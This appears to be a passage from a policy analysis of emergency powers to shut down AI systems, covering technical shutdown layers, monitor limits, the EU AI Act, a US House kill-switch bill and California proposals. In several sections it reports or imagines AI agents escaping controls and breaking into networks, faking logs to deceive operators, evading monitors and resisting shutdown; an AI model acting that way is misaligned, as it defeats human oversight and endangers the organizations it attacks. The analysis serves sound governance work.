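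Under a fixed rule, officials stop 3 of the 5 dangerous systems and wrongly stop 5 harmless ones. The 2 dangerous systems they miss cost $2,000 million and the 8 stops cost $160 million, for a total of $2,160 million. An honest official with discretion stops 4 of the dangerous systems and also wrongly stops 5 harmless ones. The one miss costs $1,000 million and the 9 stops cost $180 million, for a total of $1,180 million, which is $980 million less than under the rule.

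A dishonest official could wipe out that $980 million saving by stopping harmless systems out of spite or to gain leverage. At $20 million each, this would take 49 abusive stops, more than half of the 90 harmless systems still running. Sparing one dangerous system as a favor would also wipe out the saving, because it costs $1,000 million minus the $20 million that the stop would have cost.

The results change with L and C. The table keeps the numbers of correct and mistaken stops the same and adds the cost of stopping all 100 systems.

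| Loss prevented (L) | Cost of a stop (C) | Break-even probability | Fixed rule | Honest official | Stop all 100 | Abusive stops that use up the official's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | $20 million | 2% | $2,160 million | $1,180 million | $2,000 million | 49 |
| $1,000 million | $200 million | 20% | $3,600 million | $2,800 million | $20,000 million | 4 |
| $100 million | $20 million | 20% | $360 million | $280 million | $2,000 million | 4 |
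| $10,000 million | $20 million | 0.2% | $20,160 million | $10,180 million | $2,000 million | 499 |

The rule always costs 2L + 8C and an honest official costs L + 9C, so the official's advantage is L − C. When a stop costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, four abusive stops cancel that advantage. When the loss is 500 times the cost of a stop, canceling it would take 499 abusive stops, far more than there are systems to stop. One favor cancels the advantage in every row, because it lets through the one extra dangerous system that the official would have caught.

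Most legal protections, such as notice, a hearing and an appeal, help a company that has received an order. They don't stop an official from sparing a company as a favor, since that company won't sue. If the potential losses are large, a duty to act, or at least to publish reasons for not acting, may matter more than another layer of appeal.

This conclusion assumes that the official catches one more dangerous system than the rule does. If the official did no better than the rule, discretion would have no advantage for abuse to offset. The example also leaves out how companies change their behavior when they fear the official, and those changes could do more harm than the stops themselves.

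In the first row, stopping everything costs less than applying the rule, because the 5% chance of danger is above the break-even point of 2%. In reality, stopping all 100 systems at once would cost far more than 100 separate stops, since customers would have no other system to switch to. Holding a system back before its release costs much less, because no hospital relies on it yet. This is a good argument for testing powerful models before release instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

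### From principles to a power to block

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applied the older debate to AI when governments were just starting to regulate it, though it covered developers' safety duties rather than shutdown powers. A law might state only a broad principle, such as that advanced systems "should be safe and secure", or it might set a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities under a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They expected the law to become more rule-based over time.

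They listed seven assumptions behind this advice and conceded that more rules might be better if the assumptions were wrong. Two of them have different implications for shutdowns. One is that regulators have limited expertise and information, which is a reason not to have them write detailed rules, but also a reason not to let them switch off models on their own judgment. Another is that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for a duty to be "safe and secure" that a company can discuss with its regulator for months, but much less plausible for an order with a 90-minute deadline.

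Amodei had also wanted to wait before setting detailed rules. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, partly because Amodei thought more ambitious legislation would target the wrong risks. In his June 2026 essay he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

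Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold. The tester would be either a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results pointed to "unacceptable risks", the government could block or reverse the model's release. This power would cover only those four dangers, and the law would have to protect companies from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

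The compute threshold and the list of four dangers are fixed in advance, as Hayek would have wanted, while "unacceptable risks" is a standard that someone has to interpret. The outside assessment is the kind of check Davis favored, because officials would need evidence they had not produced themselves. If the results were public, it might even expose favoritism, since everyone could see that a model had failed its tests and stayed on the market. The essay does not name the protections against favoritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the framework it released with the essay, promises "concrete safeguards" and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

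Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own lead, and they did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. The compute threshold would exempt most small developers. Companies that publish their weights have more reason to worry. The government can't reverse a release once others have copies, so it would probably be stricter with these companies beforehand. Discretion also favours large companies, because they have the money to build relationships with officials.

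Sacks, who had defended the June order, complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that many Americans associate with long waits. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's two positions are compatible, since routine testing delays every release while a rare emergency order stops only one product. But such an order also leaves every other developer unsure when the next one will come.

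Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic two days after Amodei published the essay. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Cyberattacks are among Amodei's four dangers, so his proposal could have covered a jailbreak like the one Amazon found. But the government would have needed a third-party assessment before acting, and Amodei doesn't say how long that could take or what officials could do in the meantime.

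## What an order can physically stop

Amodei's plan would let the government reverse a model's release, but this is possible only while someone can still switch the model off. In June, Anthropic and its cloud company could switch it off within hours. In other cases, the copy officials want to stop may be running on a customer's own servers, or in a country where their orders have no force.

### Hosted services

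Even a hosted model has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a powerful system runs on many computers at once, so turning off one server achieves little. According to the German broadcaster DW, a company would carry out a shutdown under the House bill by disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Typically, the developer stops passing users' requests to the model, cancels the digital keys that customers' software uses to connect, and stops any agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Otherwise, an agent may keep working for hours after its user has logged off.

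Some companies already have much finer controls. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit offers Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that it can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and that it blocks the credentials the agent needs. A developer with controls like these could easily obey an order that named one account. An order to disable one capability, such as finding software flaws, is harder to obey because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. Anthropic's new classifier had this problem when it flagged more harmless coding requests.

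An AI system that is itself misbehaving is even harder to catch. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past the automated monitoring it used for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and repeated the test ten times. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. Newer monitors may do better, but an official should ask for figures like these before accepting "we will block only the dangerous behavior" as an alternative to a full halt.

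Noticing a problem with an AI system can take much longer than shutting the system off. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Since then, OpenAI has had an AI monitor read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, even a slow response would have come in time. Because of the 30-minute rule, staff also know in advance what to do when they are unsure, which is when people are most likely to put off a decision.

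A developer can restart a hosted model quickly, but its customers may not recover as easily. An agent that stops halfway through transferring a hospital's records might leave some of them in the old system and some in the new one. If the hospital uses the model through another firm's product, the developer may not know that the hospital is a user. When the danger allows it, an order could give customers a few minutes to finish or hand over what they are doing.

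An order to the developer also misses copies that run elsewhere. A bank or hospital that runs a model on its own machines may be as far beyond the developer's reach as the Pentagon was beyond Anthropic's, so the order would have to go to that organization.

### Copies of the weights

A large developer probably has many copies of a model's weights, because each data center that serves the model needs one and engineers keep backups. An official who wants to cut off all access to the model therefore needs a list of every copy and who holds it. Inspectors can confirm that the copies on the list exist but can't prove that there are no others.

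Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials can do little more than slow their spread. A website can remove the download page, which stops new downloads from that site. Officials could also forbid domestic cloud companies to run the model. That would inconvenience law-abiding users most, since cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run and may not recognize a modified copy. A law meant to keep a model out of circulation has to let officials act before the weights are published.

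The US government has ordered companies to delete models, though for reasons other than danger. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping users' photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures.

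In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms they had built from the data. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial-recognition systems for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models it had derived from them.

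These orders kept companies from profiting from data they should not have collected or used, but they are weak precedents for an AI emergency. All three companies settled, so none of these cases tested whether the FTC could force a developer to delete a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The FTC also had to rely largely on the companies' assurances that no copy survived. Because deletion destroys evidence, it makes sense after the investigation and any appeals, but not at the start of an emergency.

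In an emergency, officials need someone to preserve the model, as the House bill requires. To reconstruct what happened, investigators need a copy of the weights, the instructions the model was following, the safeguards around it, and a record of the tools and accounts it could use. The company has to suspend any routine deletion of logs, and it should copy the computers' working memory before anyone cuts the power, which would erase it.

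The state can check for tampering without holding the weights itself. The company can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and give it to the regulator. Investigators can later recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. This avoids creating another copy that someone could steal. A hash doesn't help if an AI system falsified the logs before anyone noticed, so the order should also cover records held by other companies, such as the cloud provider.

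### Cloud accounts and licensed chips

If a developer can't or won't stop its model, the cloud company that rents it computers can suspend its account. This is quick and doesn't require the developer's cooperation. But suspension stops everything the account runs, so a company that runs its payroll and its AI agent from the same account would lose both.

Cloud companies control the machines they rent out, but many data centers rent out only space. In this arrangement, called colocation, customers bring their own computers, and the building's operator supplies power, cooling and network connections. The operator usually can't log in to stop one program, but it can disconnect the customer's machines. Officials would also have to find the right building. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system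 are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

Officials wouldn't need to find the building if the chips needed permission to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". If the license had to be renewed regularly, an official could stop the chips by not renewing it, and the owner would have to show why they should keep running.

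A refusal to renew a chip's license would take effect only when the current license expired, which could take up to 30 days with a 30-day license. A one-day license would cut the wait to a day at most, but a fault in the licensing service that lasted longer than a day would stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals. An expired license also stops the chip whatever it is running, so a government can't use it to stop only one model.

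According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that today's systems would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would keep working for years. Licensing might therefore be useful for future hardware, but it would help little in an emergency now.

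### Electricity

In an October 2026 white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues rank cutting off a computer's electricity last on a six-step ladder of responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm deploying it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
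| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
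| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators | Many companies control the connections, missing one is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute abroad |

The first two steps already look unreliable. AI agents have acquired and used accounts that their operators did not know about, and tests suggest that they may be able to evade monitoring.

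Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, rather than on a catastrophe that threatens civilization, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs. The model's developer can't step in because its contract with the firm limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running agent.

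Officials would turn to the electricity supply only if the earlier steps had failed. The developer might be unwilling to act, or unable to, the system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might be unable to agree in time that the system was out of control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these four causes aren't independent, because a capable system could bring them about deliberately, for instance by deceiving the people who would otherwise shut it down. Multiplying their probabilities would then make the worst case look far rarer than it is. If each had a one-in-ten chance, for example, multiplying would suggest that all four coincide in only one emergency in 10,000.

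US law has no quick way to disconnect a computing site from the power grid. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for an industrial facility that must lose power immediately, or for a computing site whose activity endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then an AI agent running there could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still regard the courts as the realistic route when private firms won't act, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

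Even a lawful disconnection from the grid might not stop a data center's AI systems. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, as their designers intended. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that federal officials told East Coast data centers in July 2026 to switch to their generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning. Some sites also depend less on the grid. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering SpaceXAI's expansion.

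To make a power cut work, officials would need the site's operator to turn off its generators or turbines, or would need to send someone in to do it. An operator willing to do that could instead turn off the computers, which would be more precise. Cutting the grid connection therefore helps mainly when the operator refuses and the site's backup power is limited.

Cutting the power also works only if the system can't move quickly. Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device, and that a power cut is unlikely to stop an agent that moves faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. In a RAND paper, Vermeer considers measures against an AI system that had already spread around the world, such as a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. These would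 do so much damage that only an extreme danger could justify them.

### The switch as a target

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by lawyers and technologists, objects to the House bill on the grounds that anyone who can operate an off switch can also misuse it. They imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a mandatory switch would not solve that problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They want lawmakers to concentrate instead on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

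In a House of Commons debate in June, an MP said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The switches could have let someone disable whole public transport networks remotely.

Supporters of a switch point to the danger of not having one. Representative Ted Lieu, who co-introduced the House bill, calls the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models "warning shots". His office notes that OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, while Anthropic's models went through a connection that a vendor had left open by mistake. These incidents are good evidence that companies need to be able to stop their systems, but they don't show that attackers couldn't use the same mechanism.

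Hosted AI services already have off switches. Anthropic used its own in June, and an intruder with the right access could have done the same without any law. If an official sends an order and the company's staff carry it out, the law gives attackers little new to exploit beyond the chance to forge an order. Staff can check for forgeries by calling the official's office back.

The objection is much stronger against a switch that the government can operate remotely or that works identically at every company, because one flaw could then take down many services at once. It is probably strongest against chip licenses, because an attacker who blocked renewals could stop a large share of a country's AI compute without breaking into any data center.

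*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), a proposed British law, would require data centers to have secure channels for receiving a shutdown order and to practice carrying one out. Secure channels can still fail, but regular practice would at least show staff what a genuine order looks like.

### Models that run in other countries

Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was pursuing a similar power in the House of Lords, and that the campaign group ControlAI supported both men. The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

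Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a spokesperson explained the decision by saying that blocking access to models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or ...". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a local switch-off would do little to protect British people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

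Sobel had already given part of an answer in June, when he told the Commons that the government can regulate data centers because they are in the UK. His proposal covered cases in which an AI system run by a data center compromises essential networks. If an agent in a London data center were attacking hospitals, stopping it might end the attack, or at least slow it down, even if the same model were also available in California.

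The government's argument is sound for models that run abroad. A British order could protect British users from a faulty foreign service by blocking their access to it, but it would not stop an attack launched from a foreign server. Britain also depends on decisions made abroad. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, reminded MPs in the same debate that the US government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Fable 5. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a related concern that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

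So a British shutdown power would cover only some emergencies, and nobody knows how many. That is a reason for ministers to promise less, but a weak reason to have no power at all, since a fire brigade is useful even though it can't put out fires in other countries. The cost of keeping the power ready and the chance that ministers would abuse it are better reasons to reject it.

On October 19 the government asked for other powers, proposing an amendment that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspections could help officials find a danger sooner,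 though a foreign company with no business in Britain could probably refuse them. In November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Such an agreement could help with models that run abroad if the nations also promised to act on one another's requests.

### Orders that someone can carry out

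Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Drafters can work out much of the method beforehand. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act.

| Target | Who can carry out the order | How fast | How precisely | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Developer, and any cloud company or customer running a copy | Minutes to hours | One account or agent, or less reliably one capability | Yes, though customers may lose unfinished work |
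| Unpublished weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Days or longer, to trace the copies | One version of a model | Yes if they lock the copies away, no if they delete them all |
| Published weights | Nobody can recall them, but websites can stop new downloads | Hours, for the downloads | One model, but not altered copies | Yes, the website can restore the page |
| Cloud account | Cloud company | Minutes to hours | One customer, with everything else in the account | Yes, if the cloud company keeps the stored data |
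| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licenses | Up to the time left on the license | Certain chips, whatever they are running | Yes, by renewing the license |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator, and the site's operator for backup power | Unclear under US law | A whole site | Yes, though a sudden cut can destroy data |

A law that lets officials give orders only to "the developer" will miss many of these people. A safer law would cover anyone who controls a running copy and require large developers to keep an up-to-date list of who that is. The list would be tedious to maintain and commercially sensitive, but without it officials might spend the first day of an emergency finding out whom to call.

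Delays add up if officials must wait for each step to fail before trying the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer gets 6 hours, the cloud company gets another 6, and a court then takes 48 to issue a binding order to the site's operator. The operator would receive the order after 60 hours. If officials applied to the court at the start, they would have the order after 48 hours, and could drop it if the developer solved the problem first. A law can require officials to use the narrowest measure that works and still let them prepare broader ones.

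Companies and officials also need to practice shutdowns. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. This test would be realistic but would interrupt every hospital and business that relied on the services. A company could instead rehearse with a single data center or a group of volunteer customers, and would still find out whether its contact list was out of date or whether the engineer on duty had permission to switch anything off.

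## How current laws and bills word the power

The European Union already has a law for stopping AI systems. The United States has several proposals and some older emergency laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Nearly all of these texts use general words such as "risk", "danger" and "appropriate". An official's discretion depends more on details such as whether an incident must already have happened and whether the company can object before it has to switch anything off.

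### The EU's power over AI systems

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulators that check toys and machinery, enforce the rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on. The Commission does this through its AI Office.

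Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an operator has up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall a system after the regulator evaluates it and finds a breach. The operator's procedural rights come from an older law, Regulation 2019/1020, which covers product inspections in general. Article 18 of that regulation requires the regulator to state the exact grounds for an order and tell the operator how to appeal. Before issuing the order, the regulator must normally give the operator at least 10 working days to comment.

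Ten working days for comments and 15 for repairs add up to five weeks, not counting the evaluation. But if a threat to health, safety or another protected public interest is too urgent to wait for comments, the regulation lets an EU regulator issue the order first, hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review its decision. The regulator can also set a repair deadline much shorter than 15 working days, though it must still complete an evaluation and find a breach.

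If the operator misses the deadline and the regulator imposes a provisional restriction, the regulator must notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission decides, and the regulator must lift any restriction the Commission rejects. The company pays nothing for this check, which works even if the company would rather not challenge its regulator. But the check doesn't limit how long a restriction lasts, because a restriction that nobody objects to stays in place.

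These procedures began to apply on August 2, 2026, but many of the duties they enforce did not. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A regulator that evaluates a hiring tool today can check it against the Act's bans but not against most of the requirements written for such tools. Because Article 79 requires a breach before regulators can issue an order, the postponement also weakened their power to act against dangerous systems. Regulators might instead use Article 82, which covers systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a company could argue that this category has no legal effect yet.

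### The Commission's power over models

The Commission's power to stop a general-purpose model takes up only a few lines in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely because of what the most capable models can do;
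- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 sets a separate condition only for requests to reduce a risk. Read literally, it requires the Commission to have more evidence to ask for a better safeguard than to ask a company to take the whole model off the market. The drafters probably didn't intend this. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a company could argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a request for a better safeguard. But it would have to rely on that general principle, because Article 93 doesn't contain the requirement.

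The Act is more exact about how the Commission gathers evidence. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, a request for documents must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. The Service Desk's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 does not list what a recall request must state, although Article 94 gives model providers broadly the same rights to reasons and a hearing as Regulation 2019/1020 gives other companies.

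Providers must comply with a "request" from the Commission, although the word suggests they have a choice. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 93 contains an unusual way to end a case. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The US Commerce Department also obtained commitments from Anthropic in June, but through a private negotiation. With a formal decision, the company at least knows what it has agreed to and that the case is over. It may still promise too much while it fears a recall, and the Commission doesn't have to offer a dialogue.

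The Commission has been able to use Article 93 only since August 2, so companies have no settled practice from which to learn what "necessary and appropriate" means.

### What counts as an incident under the House bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement.

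The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The US House of Representatives bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
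- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the item about deaths and damage sets numerical thresholds, and the other three don't require any harm. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failed test from its log to get past a monitor might qualify as concealing an action. The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million therefore constrain the Secretary less than they seem to, because an official who can't yet prove 10 deaths can often argue instead that the system was pursuing an unintended goal.

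The trigger is narrow in another respect, because the incident must already have occurred. The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in a passage about the technical abilities companies must maintain. A Secretary who learned that a model was likely to cause a disaster next week would have no emergency power until something on the list had happened. The list also concentrates on AI systems that misbehave. If a person gets a model to help with a cyberattack, the Secretary might have to wait for deaths or large losses, unless the help itself counts as pursuing an unintended goal.

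The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, or during other structured testing. Without this exclusion, companies would risk a shutdown for testing their systems thoroughly. The wording does not make clear whether the exclusion still applies if a model escapes from a test into someone else's network.

### Which companies the House bill covers

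The bill covers companies that offer a large model to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. It excludes companies that use a powerful model only internally, and probably also those that only publish a model's weights.

If "such technology" means the particular model, the revenue test exempts every new model at first, because the model earned nothing the year before. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so on this reading the Secretary could not have used the power on it until 2027 at the earliest. Officials would surely read the phrase to include the company's older models, but a new company could still release the most capable model in the world and remain exempt until the calendar year after its revenue reached $500 million.

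The $100 million compute threshold also shifts over time because it depends on the current market price of cloud computing. If a developer trains a model with compute worth $150 million and prices then halve, the same compute is worth $75 million, and the model drops below the threshold although it is no less dangerous.

The Secretary could use the yearly updates to the bill's definitions to close some of these gaps. The first update is due within 90 days. Each time, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology, how developers release their weights, and any other factors the Secretary finds relevant. Updating the definitions lets them keep up with the technology, but it also gives the Secretary a large say in who is subject to the Secretary's own power. The updates have to go through rulemaking, so companies should get some warning.

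### What the Secretary can order

The bill requires each covered company to be able to stop running the model, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. An emergency order may include any of these measures, provided it is proportionate to the incident.

A separate passage lists gentler measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary has to consider these, and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, only when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The emergency clause repeats neither requirement. Its wording is broad enough to allow the gentler measures, and the requirement of proportionality favors them, but an official drafting an urgent order would find only the four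 blunt ones named there. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to consider gentler measures and the risk to infrastructure before issuing an order as well.

The power to suspend accounts is broad. Companies must be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law, or a violation of the company's own terms of service. Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary could arguably order a company to remove customers for breaking terms that the company might have chosen not to enforce. A court might reject such an order as disproportionate if those customers had nothing to do with the incident.

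A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and telemetry, tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for example by an audit or inspection, and report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order. The bill sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

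### Contesting an order under the House bill

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and its petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. If an order arrives at noon on a Monday and the company petitions at the Wednesday noon deadline, its model may have been offline for a week by the time the petition is refused, without any official explaining why.

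Counting silence as a refusal spares the company an indefinite wait, because it knows after five days that its petition has failed. But it gives a Secretary with a weak case little reason to write an answer that a court could later find fault with.

The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in September, to review the order. It has 60 days from the order to do so, even if it petitions the Secretary first and is refused. The bill doesn't require that petition. The bill doesn't set a deadline for the court or specify how much evidence the Secretary needs.

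The Secretary can fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, but must first offer it a hearing. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is more than 14 times the roughly $1.4 million a day it takes in from the technology. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in more than the maximum fine each day, so it might find it cheaper to disobey for a while. The Attorney General can also sue for a court order, which probably matters more to companies of that size.

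The bill has no expiry clause, so an order stays in force even if the Secretary ignores the petition and never reviews the order, unless a court ends it.

### California's two kinds of order

California's proposal grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the legislative database LegiPlex. Developers would also have had to describe when they would use that ability, but the bill would not have given a state official a general power to order a shutdown.

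In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. While it was still in the legislature, a California Assembly analysis described its shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only". It also described a duty to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The House bill gives companies 15 days to report any incident, however urgent, so a Secretary who relied on those reports could learn of a loss of control two weeks late.

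Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes this as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until November 16 to advise on several changes to the law, including a mandatory "kill switch" for the most advanced models. An independent verification organization, a private body that the state certifies to check AI models, would have to keep confirming that the switch worked.

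The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further. It recommends that companies develop verified ways to shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The report separates two kinds of order. A shutdown order would respond to an imminent threat and take effect at once. A corrective order would deal with less urgent problems, and the company could contest it before it took effect. This division largely follows the distinction between danger and non-compliance.

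The separation depends on how strictly the law defines "imminent". That definition would determine both whether officials can shut a model down and whether the company can argue its case first. An official who expected a long dispute over a corrective order would be tempted to call the problem imminent. But "imminent threat" also covers harm that hasn't happened yet, while the House bill's list covers only past incidents. California could stop a model before it did any harm, but officials would be acting on a prediction.

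The report's proposal would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would apply to research inside a company, including work on models that no customer has used. The House bill, by contrast, covers only technology that a company offers to others.

A California shutdown order could affect users far beyond the state. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. If one of them runs a single hosted service for everyone, the shutdown could also cut off access to the model for users in Texas or Germany.

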